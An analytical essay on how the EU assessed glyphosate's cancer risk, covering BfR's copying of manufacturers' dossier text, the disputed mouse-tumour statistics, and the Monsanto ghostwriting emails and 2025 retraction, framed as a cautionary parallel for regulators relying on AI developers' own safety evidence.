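# The copied glyphosate assessment and the Monsanto papers as a warning about AI developers' own safety evidence

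## How the EU assessed glyphosate and why two agencies reached different verdicts

Public bodies have disagreed since 2015 about whether glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup and the world's most widely used weedkiller, can cause cancer. In March of that year, the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. In November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard, and the EU later renewed its approval. Critics say the EU relied too much on the manufacturers. They point out that the German authority that wrote the first assessment copied long passages from the manufacturers' application, and that company emails released in US lawsuits suggest Monsanto staff ghostwrote text that other people signed.

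The glyphosate dispute grew out of a normal regulatory practice in which the company that wants to sell a product supplies most of the evidence that it is safe. AI regulators depend on developers in much the same way, for test results, summaries and safety arguments about the developers' own models. In both cases, it matters who produced the data, who judged it, and who was said to have judged it. Arguments about glyphosate often fail to distinguish between these three.

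### From the dossier to the vote

The EU approves pesticides in two stages. It first approves the active substance, the chemical that kills the weeds. Each member state then authorises the products sold on its territory, which combine the active substance with other ingredients called co-formulants. An approval lasts a fixed number of years, and to renew it manufacturers submit a dossier of their studies, summaries and arguments. The applicant for glyphosate was the Glyphosate Task Force (GTF), a group of companies that included Monsanto.

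The dossier contains two kinds of study. Industry studies are safety tests that the manufacturer pays for, run to official test guidelines and usually unpublished. Published studies appear in the open scientific literature and come mostly from researchers outside the companies. According to a June 2017 EFSA statement, the law requires the applicant to search for and collect peer-reviewed studies from the ten years before submission, and lets the applicant give its own views in the dossier. The regulator therefore receives the manufacturers' account of independent research together with the research itself.

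One member state, the rapporteur, checks the dossier and writes the Renewal Assessment Report (RAR). Germany was the rapporteur for glyphosate, and the final RAR ran to 4,322 pages. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) wrote the health chapters, and its Federal Environment Agency (UBA) assessed the published studies on environmental effects. Once the rapporteur submits its draft, EFSA opens it to public comment and consults experts in the other member states. EFSA can also ask the applicant for more information. The rapporteur answers the comments and revises the RAR, and the national experts meet to discuss any remaining disputes. EFSA writes the conclusion after a last round of comments from the states.

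These later steps can change the result. Germany had proposed no acute reference dose, which is the most glyphosate a person can safely take in at one meal or in one day. The peer review set one at 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, according to an explanatory note published with EFSA's conclusion (EFSA, 2015).

The European Commission proposes a decision based on that conclusion, and representatives of the member states vote on it. The proposal needs a qualified majority, which is based on population as well as the number of states. If neither the first vote nor an appeal produces such a majority for or against, the Commission can decide alone, as it did for glyphosate in 2023.

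The preamble to the EU's pesticide law, Regulation 1107/2009, makes industry responsible for demonstrating that its products do no harm. EU legislators explained the reasoning more fully in a 2019 law on the transparency of food safety assessments. They argued that health is better protected when a company must prove a substance safe before selling it than when the authorities must prove it dangerous before banning it, and that public money should not pay for costly studies that help a company bring a product to market. Both reasons are decent, but this arrangement gives control of the tests to the party with the most to gain from a good result.

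### Good Laboratory Practice and the Klimisch score

The regulators' main safeguard against that conflict of interest is Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), an international standard for how a laboratory plans, records and archives a safety test. Inspectors certify and audit the laboratories. Governments introduced the standard after discovering widespread fraud in commercial chemical testing, and it makes results harder to invent or lose. GLP does not address whether a study was designed in a way that could detect the harm in question.

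Assessors also grade each study's reliability, commonly with the Klimisch score, which employees of the chemical company BASF published in 1997. A score of 1 means reliable without restriction, 2 means reliable with restrictions, 3 means not reliable, and 4 means not assignable, usually for lack of detail. The top grade depends heavily on whether a study followed official test guidelines and GLP. Industry studies nearly always do, because regulators require it. University researchers seldom work under GLP and often choose newer or more sensitive methods than the guidelines prescribe, so their studies rarely earn a 1, however good they are.

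EFSA's guidance says that a study is not irrelevant just because it was done without Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), and EFSA reports that it dismissed several industry studies of glyphosate for their deficiencies. A published study with a Klimisch score of 2 (reliable with restrictions) still counts. The objection that the score favours industry studies is stronger where assessors used it outside its purpose. The score was designed for experimental toxicology, but BfR applied it to a study of cancer among US farmers by De Roos and colleagues (2003) and gave that study a 3 (not reliable). IARC's experts credited the same study with several strengths.

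### The main dates

- 2012: the GTF submits its dossier to Germany.
- December 2013: Germany completes the draft RAR, and public consultation follows in 2014.
- March 2015: IARC classifies glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. The Commission asks EFSA to take the finding into account, and BfR adds a review of it to the RAR in August.
- November 2015: EFSA publishes its conclusion.
- March 2017: the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which classifies chemicals by their hazards, finds that the evidence does not meet the criteria for a carcinogen, as IFT's *European Chemicals Agency concludes glyphosate is not a carcinogen* reported.
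- 27 November 2017: the EU renews the approval for five years. The European Parliament opposed the decision and called for approvals to rest on published, independent studies, according to *The need for independent research on the health effects of glyphosate-based herbicides*.
- November 2023: the Commission renews the approval for ten years, to 15 December 2033. EFSA's *Glyphosate*, the agency's page on the substance, lists four joint rapporteurs for this round (France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden) and a RAR of about 11,000 pages.

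### The two verdicts

In March 2015, IARC brought together 17 experts from 11 countries for a week. They put glyphosate in group 2A, "probably carcinogenic to humans". Some news reports say "possibly", the term for the weaker group 2B. The experts found "limited" evidence of cancer in humans, "sufficient" evidence in laboratory animals and "strong" evidence of genotoxicity, or damage to DNA (IARC, 2015). IARC uses "limited" to mean that studies have found an association and a causal reading is credible, but chance, bias or some other factor could still account for it.

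EFSA concluded that glyphosate is "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans" and unlikely to damage DNA in living organisms. EFSA (2015) reported in a fact sheet that experts from all but one member state agreed. The dissenting state thought the human evidence was enough to list glyphosate as a suspected carcinogen.

### Why the agencies disagreed

The two agencies reached different verdicts partly because they had access to different data. IARC considers only public data, while EFSA's reviewers also had the full reports of unpublished industry studies. EFSA considered nine long-term rat studies, three of which IARC did not evaluate, and five mouse studies, compared with IARC's two. IARC knew that further studies existed, but it would not use figures available only in summary tables attached to a published article, because they lacked the detail needed for an independent check.

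IARC and EFSA both used animal data that companies had produced, but they disagreed over how to judge them. BfR pointed out in its *Frequently asked questions regarding the different assessments of the carcinogenic effect* (2015) that the rodent findings behind IARC's "sufficient" rating came from industry-funded experiments. IARC knew these experiments through earlier reviews by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and a joint UN expert panel.

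EFSA gave most weight to a second difference, which was in what the agencies assessed. EU law separates the active substance from the finished products, so EFSA assessed glyphosate alone, whereas IARC also assessed the products people spray. Some studies of products had found DNA damage, which EFSA thought was probably caused by co-formulants. One of these, POE-tallowamine, is more toxic than glyphosate on several measures. The difference matters a good deal for the human studies, since farmers handle products and never the pure chemical. But it does not fully explain the disagreement, because IARC also found sufficient animal evidence and strong evidence of DNA damage for "pure" glyphosate.

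When the two agencies assessed the same animal data, they used different statistical tests. A pairwise test compares each dosed group with the undosed controls. A trend test checks whether tumours become more frequent as the dose rises, and it can detect a steady increase that no single pairwise comparison shows. IARC relied on trend tests and found significant increases. EFSA gave precedence to the pairwise tests specified in the study plans, and found no significant increase in any study it considered valid. It added that the extra tumours appeared mostly at very high doses, which had other toxic effects on the animals, and that the tumour numbers fell within the range for untreated animals in the same laboratories' earlier experiments. IARC denies that toxicity explains the tumours.

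It makes sense to hold to a plan made beforehand, since an analyst who picks the test after seeing the data has more chances to find a significant result. But under the OECD guidance that both EFSA and its critics cite, a significant result in either kind of test is enough to reject chance as the explanation. The guidance also says that a significant result may not matter biologically, so each side can cite a part that supports its position.

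EFSA and IARC had the same human evidence, as EFSA stated in its *Specific responses to the open letter sent by Prof. Christopher Portier*, a reply to 96 scientists who had attacked its conclusion. Portier had taken part in the IARC review as an invited specialist. The studies dealt with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. De Roos and colleagues had found that 36 of 650 patients reported exposure to glyphosate, or 5.5%, against 61 of 1,933 people without the disease, or 3.2%. The Agricultural Health Study, which followed US farmers and pesticide applicators over time, found almost no difference. In that study, 71 of 41,035 exposed people developed the disease, or about 0.17%, against 21 of 13,280 others, or about 0.16%. None of these figures is adjusted for age or exposure to other pesticides.

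IARC thought the follow-up in the second study was too short to outweigh the other studies, and its pooled analysis of all the studies showed a statistically significant association. EFSA stressed the inconsistency between studies, the unreliability of remembered exposure and farmers' use of other pesticides. It called the evidence "very limited", while IARC called it "limited". EFSA also acknowledged that the earlier disagreements influenced this one, because an association in farmers looks less likely to be causal to someone who has already decided that glyphosate neither damages DNA nor causes tumours in animals.

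The public heard a simpler explanation, based on the difference between hazard and risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm, and risk is the chance of harm at the doses people encounter. BfR wrote that IARC had assessed only hazard, while BfR had assessed risk. Specialists in Fox News' *Mixed message on weed killer reflects reality of scientific uncertainty* suggested that both agencies were probably right in their own contexts.

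The difference between hazard and risk does not explain the disagreement, because EFSA's conclusion was also about carcinogenic hazard. EFSA reached it under the EU's rules for classifying chemicals, which adopt IARC's definitions of "sufficient" and "limited" evidence. ECHA officials Ryan and Rasenberg (2023) explained in *EU hazard classification of glyphosate* that their agency considers hazard alone. It too found no case for classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. BfR's further statement that glyphosate poses no cancer risk when people use it properly is about risk and could be compatible with IARC's verdict, but EFSA's hazard finding contradicts that verdict.

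### The cancer question in late 2026

In 2025 the Ramazzini Institute in Bologna published the Global Glyphosate Study, in which rats received glyphosate through their mothers before birth and then in drinking water for 104 weeks. The researchers reported increases in several cancers, including leukaemia, at doses that the EU treats as safe, according to Henderson's *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*. The Commission asked ECHA and EFSA whether the results affected their earlier conclusions. BfR thought they did not, because the study's design made it hard to compare with older studies, and asked for the raw data. On 8 September 2026 ECHA's Risk Assessment Committee decided that the study did not change its view that glyphosate should not be classified as a carcinogen. A written explanation was to follow within a few months.

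Other scientists drew the opposite conclusion from the same years of research. At a symposium in Seattle in March 2026, Portier said the evidence had "become stronger since 2015", according to The New Lede's *Scientists call for urgent action on glyphosate, citing strong links to cancer* (2026).

In November 2026 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) posted three preprints: a review of the animal studies, a review of the human studies and a summary of both. According to NIEHS, the NIH institute responsible, the US health department requested the work in late 2025. The summary concluded that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", but that the effects were generally small and did not appear in every study. Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*, objected that the reviews contain no new data and that the two best human studies show no link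 with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that welcomed the preprints, agrees that they review existing research and says that they differ from EPA's assessment mainly in method (*Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer*, 2026).

A new review of old studies can still be useful, but this one gives no formal verdict. According to NIEHS's *Protocol Development* page, the team dropped the step of grading the overall evidence when it decided to write for journals. The team found a positive association in humans and could not reasonably rule out chance, which is close to what IARC meant by "limited" evidence in 2015.

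EPA holds that glyphosate is not likely to cause cancer and has not yet responded in substance. A federal court threw out its earlier finding in 2022. EPA had scheduled a new risk assessment for late 2026, but *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026) reported in September that the agency expected to finish it in early 2027.

Britain, which now runs its own approvals, opened a consultation on a draft renewal assessment of glyphosate on 3 December 2026. Comments close on 1 February 2027, and the regulator has extended the current approval to 29 December 2027 to leave time for a decision, according to HSE's *Public consultation opens on the renewal assessment of glyphosate in Great Britain* (2026). That decision may not last long, because Britain will follow the EU's approvals, including the one for glyphosate, under a trade agreement expected to apply from March 2028.

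## The copied passages, the agencies' defence and whether the verdict depended on them

In September 2017 newspapers across the EU reported that BfR had copied passages of its glyphosate assessment word for word from the manufacturers' dossier. A Guardian article had already raised this suspicion in May 2015, and Germany's agriculture ministry had told parliament that the chapters on the scientific literature contained only assessments written by BfR staff.

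*Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste* (Weber and Burtscher-Schaden, 2019) is the fullest comparison of the two documents. Nine members and substitute members of the European Parliament's special committee on pesticide approvals, all from the Socialist, Green and Left groups, commissioned it. Weber is a plagiarism researcher. Burtscher-Schaden, whose earlier book had accused the authorities of copying, is a biochemist at GLOBAL 2000, an Austrian environmental campaign group. Neither the sponsors nor Burtscher-Schaden were neutral, but the two researchers published their raw data, so anyone can check the counts.

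### What the text comparison found

The two authors ran text-matching software on the published parts of the dossier and on three parts of the RAR: BfR's health volume, UBA's annex on published environmental studies, and the summary volume. Software can find matching text but cannot show whether a reader would be misled about who wrote it, so the authors read the matches and sorted them. They called copying "benign" if BfR had declared it or kept the source. They called it plagiarism if BfR had presented the applicant's words as its own, the definition in BfR's own rules on scientific practice.

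| Part of the RAR | Share of the health volume | Text copied | Text classed as plagiarism |
|---|---|---|---|
| BfR on industry studies | 66.7% | 81.4% | 0% |
| BfR on published studies | 20.6% | 72.8% | 50.1% |
| Rest of the health volume | 12.7% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Whole health volume | 100% | about 70% | about 10.5% |
| UBA on published environmental studies | separate annex | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The 50.1% plagiarism figure covers only the text on published studies, which fills about a fifth of the health volume. By character count, about a tenth of that volume is plagiarised, and the volume is only part of the RAR. It would therefore be wrong to say that BfR plagiarised half of its assessment.

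But that tenth contained many of the judgments on independent research. The chapters on published studies included 58 Klimisch evaluations, all with the same grades and remarks as in the dossier. The 30 comments that followed some of these evaluations also came from the dossier, although BfR's introduction described them as the rapporteur's own. BfR kept the applicant's references to the authors in eight of the comments and put the other 22 under the neutral heading "Additional comments". One of those 22 had appeared in the dossier as a Monsanto review by John Acquavella and Donna Farmer. The 46-page chapter on DNA damage was about 94% copied, and BfR had left out the name of its author, Larry Kier, who also figures in the later dispute over ghostwriting.

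BfR even copied much of the section headed "General introduction and explanation of the approach taken by RMS" (the rapporteur member state). The part on published studies described how Monsanto had reviewed the literature. BfR changed the wording to attribute the comments after each grade to the rapporteur.

Weber and Burtscher-Schaden conclude that BfR meant to deceive, but admit they cannot know what its staff were thinking. Somebody must have edited those lines, so the names were not lost by accident during pasting. But an official fitting text into a standard template might have made the same edits without wanting to hide anything. The comparison is much better evidence of what readers were told than of BfR's motives.

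### The agencies' defence

BfR and EFSA cite the legal procedure in their defence, under which the applicant summarises both its own studies and the published ones. EFSA (2017) explained in a statement on the allegations that if the rapporteur has checked a summary or an evaluation and agrees with it, it may put the text straight into its report. On this view, rewriting a correct summary would take time and add nothing to safety. BfR says that it reviewed all the original studies, deleted many false or scientifically invalid passages, and replaced or supplemented interpretations it did not accept. According to BfR's *Glyphosate assessment* (2017), authorities had handled more than 450 other pesticide substances in the same way.

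BfR also says that readers could tell the applicants' text from its own. For the industry studies, it reproduced the applicants' descriptions for transparency and added its own critical comments in italics. Its president, Andreas Hensel, told the European Parliament in 2018 that an assessment report is a document between authorities, so administrative standards apply, not those for a doctoral thesis.

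The agencies add that nobody relied on BfR alone. More than 70 experts from public bodies in the member states and Norway took part in EFSA's peer review. After IARC's classification, BfR also went back to the original studies and wrote an addendum. It says this addendum, not the RAR, was the central basis for the cancer assessment.

Much of this defence is sound, since matching text does not prove that nobody checked it and a regulator has no duty to be original. The defence is weaker on the published studies, where the agencies had to show that BfR made the judgments it signed. If BfR had graded 58 studies independently, it would probably have disagreed with the applicant at least occasionally. Some disagreements may have left no trace, since BfR says it deleted passages it thought wrong, but 58 matching grades with matching reasons still need an explanation.

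The italic comments do not provide one, because they appear only after industry studies, where Weber and Burtscher-Schaden found no plagiarism. José Tarazona, the head of EFSA's pesticides unit, defended BfR at a parliamentary hearing by citing two such comments, both from the industry chapters. A German television reporter later showed him the chapter on DNA damage, and he could not point to any comment by BfR in it. He replied that the authorities' conclusions were in the summary volume and that this volume contained no copying. In the text comparison, 11.4% of it matched the dossier, and almost all the plagiarism was in the section on cancer.

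Hensel's point about theses answers a charge of academic misconduct, but it doesn't help readers who need to know whose judgment a grade represents. In a 2015 statement for the German parliament, one such reader, the epidemiologist Eberhard Greiser, accused BfR of falsifying the contents of studies, apparently without realising that the applicant had written the passages he objected to.

UBA's annex is the best test of whether the procedure required copying, because UBA worked on the same substance, for the same report and from the same applicant's dossier. The annex also dealt with published studies. In it, UBA described its method in its own words, set the applicant's way of grading beside its own, and gave each study a separate "UBA score". Only 2.5% of the annex's text matched the dossier, mostly because both quoted the same abstracts. The comparison does not cover UBA's treatment of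 industry studies, but it shows that a German authority could assess the literature independently under these rules.

BfR was right, though, that copying was common. According to Weber and Burtscher-Schaden, Bavarian Broadcasting reported in December 2018 that 15 of 25 other renewal assessments by various European authorities contained text copied without a reference to the source. This makes it less likely that BfR was doing Monsanto a special favour and suggests that copying was a habit across the system. That would be harder to correct than a single favour, because the reviewers in other member states may copy in their own assessments too.

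### The mouse study whose result changed

The clearest evidence that copying affected the science comes from a 2009 mouse study sponsored by the manufacturer Nufarm. The number of male mice with malignant lymphoma rose with the dose, from 0 in the control group to 1, 2 and 5. In its summary, the GTF reported no treatment-related findings in the tissues of any group.

BfR copied that summary, as it had said it would, but it also agreed with the summary in its own italic comment, which was supposed to show that BfR had checked it. The version that went out for public consultation in April 2014 read "no increase in malignant lymphoma". On 31 March 2015, eleven days after IARC announced its classification, BfR changed this to "a weak increase" that was not statistically significant. In its addendum that August, BfR reported a statistically significant increase with dose.

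Weber and Burtscher-Schaden point out in a note that the summary volume of December 2013 had already listed the counts of 0, 1, 2 and 5 and called the increase non-significant. So someone at BfR had seen the tumours before the consultation, and the draft contradicted itself. The more lasting mistake was statistical. BfR explained in the addendum that it had at first relied on the statistical evaluations supplied with the study reports. When it analysed the mouse studies itself, it found eight significant increases in tumours, seven of which it had previously missed.

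The result depends on which mice one compares. Greim, Saltmiras and colleagues (2015) report in *Evaluation of carcinogenic potential of the herbicide glyphosate*, an industry-sponsored review, that each group had 51 male mice and that the groups' feed contained 0, 500, 1,500 or 5,000 parts per million of glyphosate. They too noted a dose-response for lymphoma in males.

A pairwise test compares the five cases at the top dose with the zero cases among the controls. If five cases fell at random among the 102 mice in these two groups, all five would be in the top-dose group about 2.8% of the time. A two-sided test also counts the chance of all five being among the controls, which doubles the figure to a p-value of about 0.056. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05, so this one just misses. The test excludes the three cases at the middle doses.

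A trend test uses all 204 mice and gives each case the dose of its group. If the eight cases were unrelated to dose, the expected sum of their doses would be 14,000, eight times the average dose of 1,750. The sum is 28,500 (one case at 500, two at 1,500 and five at 5,000), which is about 2.7 standard deviations higher and gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.004. This method is approximate with so few cases. Portier (2020) used an exact version in *A comprehensive analysis of the animal carcinogenicity data for glyphosate* and got 0.007.

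The same mouse data can therefore be called "not significant" or "highly significant". The pairwise result also depends on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided, since a one-sided test gives p = 0.028, which is significant. De Seze and de Bruijn (2017), officials at the two EU agencies, rightly warned against switching to a one-sided test after a two-sided test has found no significant effect. But the trend is significant either way, because doubling Portier's exact p-value to allow for both directions gives 0.014.

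### Why the agencies still discounted the tumours

A significant trend does not prove that glyphosate caused the lymphomas. These tumours are among the most common in this strain of mouse, and the 2009 control group happened to have none. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017) compares the study with three others in the same strain, whose control groups had 2, 4 and 2 cases among about 50 males each. At doses of roughly 800 to 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the four studies had 5, 4, 0 and 6 cases. If glyphosate caused lymphoma at those doses, one would expect the counts to be more consistent.

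ECHA's scientific committee saw a tendency towards more lymphomas in high-dose males in four of five mouse studies. It decided against classification because the numbers varied widely and were mostly within the range seen in untreated animals. ECHA (2017) wrote to its critics that the increase did not appear in female mice or in rats, and that there was no matching rise in other damage to the lymph nodes.

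The agencies' argument about very high, toxic doses is a reasonable objection to two mouse studies with top doses above 4,000 milligrams per kilogram, but it does not apply to the 2009 study. Males in that study received at most 810, below the recommended ceiling of 1,000, and Tarazona and colleagues list no adverse effects at any dose.

Portier disputes the claim of inconsistency. Two of the four studies lasted 18 months and two lasted 24, and older mice develop more tumours regardless of exposure. When he pooled the 18-month studies, he found a significant lymphoma trend in males (p = 0.005). He found no significant trend in males when he pooled the 24-month studies (p = 0.686) or all four (p = 0.093). He also found a significant pooled trend in females, which counts against the argument that only males were affected. His case is stronger than the agencies' summary suggests, but for males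 it depends on separating the studies by length.

Peter Clausing of the campaign group PAN Germany, Claire Robinson of GMWatch and Burtscher-Schaden went further in a 2018 paper, arguing that the agencies had broken their own rules for weighing evidence. PAN Germany (2018) stated that following those rules would "inevitably" have led to a ban. That claim is too strong, because the rules call for expert judgment about consistency and biological relevance, and competent people can judge these data differently. The same three critics made a better point in GLOBAL 2000's *Response to ECHA* (2017), where they complained that nobody outside the agencies could see how they had weighed the evidence.

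In an open letter in May 2017, Portier, whom BfR described as a consultant to a non-governmental organisation, listed eight other tumour findings. De Seze and de Bruijn acknowledged that neither the RAR nor Germany's later report to ECHA had specifically documented seven of the eight. They said the assessors had not overlooked these findings but had considered them irrelevant. GLOBAL 2000 called this explanation impossible to believe.

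The agencies had a good explanation for at least one of the findings. In the 2009 mouse study, malignant lung tumours in males rose from 5 in the control group to 11 at the top dose. Benign lung tumours can turn malignant, so it makes sense to count both kinds together. From the control group to the top dose, the combined totals were 14, 12, 16 and 15. When Portier later analysed the combined figures, he found no significant trend either. If the RAR had included this explanation, other experts could have checked it two years earlier.

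The exchange also shows a limit of the later reviews. ECHA's committee concentrates on the findings in the report it receives and does not routinely search the original study reports for others. It did consult the originals for glyphosate, but in an ordinary case the first assessor's choice of what to include will largely determine what later reviewers look at.

### The human studies

BfR graded the study by De Roos and colleagues "not reliable", one of the 58 grades that matched the applicant's. According to Weber and Burtscher-Schaden, the GTF gave the same grade, a 3, to every study that reported more non-Hodgkin lymphoma among people exposed to glyphosate, and BfR adopted them all. Greiser said that the reasons given for these grades misrepresented the studies, and that BfR could easily have found this by checking. He later wrote an opinion for GLOBAL 2000, but his first statement was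 for parliament.

These grades could have removed the human evidence from the assessment altogether, but later reviewers kept it in. EFSA's experts discussed the lymphoma studies at a meeting before calling the evidence "very limited". ECHA's committee accepted that some studies and pooled analyses showed a weak association, but could not rule out chance, bias or other causes. Both gave weight to the Agricultural Health Study, which had found no clear link.

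Portier (2016) and his co-authors objected that this study included only 92 cases of the disease. Its estimate of relative risk was 1.1, with a range of uncertainty from 0.7 to 1.9, so the data fit anything from a modest reduction in risk to nearly a doubling. This is a serious disagreement about how much a small but well-designed study can show. The copied grades do not settle it, and the later reviewers did not need them to reach their view.

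### Whether the copying changed the verdict

Weber and Burtscher-Schaden say unequivocally that the verdict depended on the copied passages. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that BfR adopted the applicant's errors and presented them as its own assessment. It accepted the applicant's statistics for the mouse studies and the applicant's grades for the human studies. At least one error also affected how BfR judged another study. It used the supposedly non-significant lymphoma findings from the 2009 mouse study as a reason to dismiss a significant increase in a second mouse study as chance. EFSA later excluded the second study because of a probable viral infection.

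The evidence does not show that BfR would have reached a different verdict if it had written every page itself. The closest thing to a test is the addendum of August 2015, in which BfR replaced the company's statistics with its own, found the eight significant increases, and still concluded that glyphosate was not carcinogenic. EFSA's experts and ECHA's committee, who had the corrected figures, then agreed.

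The test is imperfect because BfR was reviewing a conclusion it had already defended in public. Germany also wrote the report that ECHA's committee worked from, so the later reviews did not start completely afresh. A fairer test would have given the original studies to assessors who had read neither the applicant's summary nor BfR's first draft, but nobody arranged one before the 2017 vote.

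## The Monsanto papers and the evidence regulators could not see

BfR's copying hid who had written parts of an official report. The Monsanto papers raise the similar question of whether Monsanto employees wrote journal reviews of glyphosate's safety that outside scientists then signed.

The papers became public because thousands of Americans with non-Hodgkin lymphoma sued Monsanto, blaming Roundup for their illness. Before a US civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. The plaintiffs obtained internal Monsanto emails this way, and a federal court unsealed many of them in 2017.

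### The emails and the company's denial

The best-known email dates from February 2015, shortly before IARC's meeting. In it, a Monsanto employee discussed how the company could work with outside scientists to produce a new review of glyphosate. The employee wrote that hiring experts in every major field would be expensive, and that it would cost less to hire only some while "we ghost-write" certain sections, according to California Insider. One option was to add the names of the toxicologists Helmut Greim and either Larry Kier or David Kirkland. Monsanto would do the writing and the experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", according to the text quoted in Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). The employee cited a precedent: "Recall that is how we handled Williams Kroes & Munro, 2000."

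That precedent was a long review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro in the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*. It concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people under expected conditions of use.

Monsanto said in 2017 that it had not ghostwritten the review. New York Medical College, where Williams worked, looked into the allegation that year and found no evidence for it. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, has called similar allegations about two later reviews "absurd".

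The email is still strong evidence about the 2000 review, because the writer was reminding colleagues of what the company had done before and had no obvious reason to make it up. It doesn't show how much of the text Monsanto employees wrote. It is much weaker evidence about a 2013 review by Kier and Kirkland or a 2015 review by Greim and colleagues, since the writer only suggested putting the names of Greim, Kier and Kirkland on a different paper.

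A later episode makes the denial harder to accept. In 2016, *Critical Reviews in Toxicology* published a supplement presented as an independent review of whether glyphosate causes cancer. Monsanto had funded and secretly edited it, according to the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the groups that asked for its retraction. The journal kept the articles but attached an "Expression of Concern" because the authors had not accurately disclosed Monsanto's role.

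### EFSA's defence and the chapter on DNA damage

In May 2017 the European Commission asked EFSA how the ghostwriting allegations, if true, would affect the EU assessment. EFSA replied in June that they would have no effect. Its experts had considered about 700 references on toxicity in mammals, and only two of them, Williams (2000) and Kier and Kirkland (2013), were reviews named in the Monsanto papers. BfR included the Greim review only in its addendum, because IARC had mentioned it.

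EFSA gave two further reasons. First, the experts were "under no illusion" about the reviews' links with industry, because both reviews declared them. Kier and Kirkland stated that the GTF had paid them, and Williams and his co-authors acknowledged that Monsanto had given them unpublished studies. Second, the experts had the full reports of the industry studies that the two reviews summarised, and relied mainly on those. EFSA added that nothing in the Monsanto papers suggested that companies had falsified the raw data.

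The last two points are the strongest. A regulator with the original study has little need for a summary, whoever wrote it, and the emails EFSA was asked about concern how tests were interpreted, not their results.

The other points are weaker. A declaration that Monsanto supplied studies does not disclose that Monsanto employees wrote the text. The count of two references in 700 also leaves out the most direct way a paid author's judgments reached the EU assessment. Nearly all of BfR's chapter on DNA damage came from a literature review credited to Kier, and BfR had left out his name. The 2013 article disclosed who had paid him, but experts in other member states could not see that from BfR's chapter.

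The chapter dealt with published studies, so reviewers could look up the originals, and BfR's later addendum also makes it less likely that Kier's text determined the outcome. But in its statement, EFSA answered only the Commission's question about two journal articles. It did not address whether the same industry-paid author had influenced the assessment by another route.

### The retraction of the 2000 review

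Most people who cited the 2000 review had no access to the studies behind it. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, and Alexander Kaurov, who studies how science reaches the public, traced those citations in *The afterlife of a ghost-written paper* (2025) and found that the review was among the most-cited 0.1% of papers on glyphosate. In both academic work and policy documents, most citations carried no caveat, even after 2017, according to an excerpt quoted by the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2025).

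Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review in July 2025. In the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, they called it "concerning" that nobody had asked before. Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's two chief editors, retracted it late that year.

In his retraction notice, he took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer. He cited the authors' lack of independence, the failure to disclose what Monsanto employees had contributed, and the possibility that Monsanto had paid the authors. He also objected that the conclusions on cancer rested solely on unpublished studies (Nestle, 2026, *Journal retracts paper exonerating glyphosate (Roundup) from any harm to humans*) and that the authors had left out other unpublished studies that existed at the time. Williams, the only surviving author, did not respond to the editor's questions.

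Oreskes and Kaurov (2026) went further in *Brief of Amici Curiae Naomi Oreskes and Alexander A. Kaurov*, telling the US Supreme Court that EPA based its conclusion on glyphosate "in large part" on the review. That is hard to reconcile with the timing, because EPA had already classified glyphosate as unlikely to cause cancer in 1991, nine years before the review appeared, as the Court noted in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). But their evidence does show that EPA was still citing the review as "open literature" in December 2017, months after the emails became public.

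Sixty-six researchers, most of them toxicologists, want the retraction reversed. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) point out that the notice identifies no scientific error in the review and no proven fraud. They write that Monsanto could not have shared the omitted studies because they belonged to its competitors, and that the review disclosed this limit. They also object that the editor acted without his co-editors' signatures, relied on emails that had been public for eight years, and apparently did not contact the company scientists whom the review thanks by name.

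The point about competitors' studies undercuts the suggestion that the authors picked convenient data. The argument that later work confirmed the review is less convincing. Regulators who had the missing studies did reach similar conclusions, but among the other confirmations, the Greim review is itself under investigation and the 2016 supplement carries an expression of concern. Borgert and colleagues also cite EFSA to support their statement that earlier inquiries found no merit in the ghostwriting claims. EFSA never investigated who wrote the review. It considered what would follow if the allegation were true, and wrote that Monsanto "might have" ghostwritten it.

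The main disagreement is over whether false authorship counts as a flaw when nobody has shown the science to be wrong. When a paper reports an experiment, others can check the data or repeat the work. A review depends more on its authors' judgment about which studies to trust, and in 2000 outsiders could not read most of the industry studies. Readers had to rely on the judgment of the three named authors, so it matters a good deal if someone else decided which studies to trust.

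Some of the editorial's signatories have interests of their own. In the original version of 14 July 2026, before Borgert's corrigendum (2026), ten of the 66 declared that they had worked for bodies with a possible interest in glyphosate or taken part in regulatory or legal proceedings on behalf of such parties. Borgert was one of the ten. Greim, who also signed, was not, but the declarations covered only the previous five years and his review appeared in 2015. Another signatory, Peter Boogaard, edits the journal that published both reviews now under investigation. The signatories object that Kaurov and Oreskes's study was paid for by the Rockefeller Family Fund, which they link to litigation campaigns against industry.

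Taylor & Francis, which publishes that journal, is investigating the 2013 and 2015 reviews after requests from Kaurov, Oreskes and Jason MacLean, who has been an expert witness for plaintiffs. It had reported no outcome by mid-June 2026. Kirkland told Retraction Watch that nobody had ghostwritten the 2013 review and that he had deliberately ignored the manufacturers' suggestions. Christian Strupp, who co-wrote the 2015 review, stands by it.

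The complaint against the 2015 review looks weaker than the one against the 2000 review, because the later review disclosed that its second author, David Saltmiras, worked for Monsanto. It also helped outsiders by giving tumour counts from unpublished studies, including the disputed 2009 mouse study.

### Studies that never reached EU regulators

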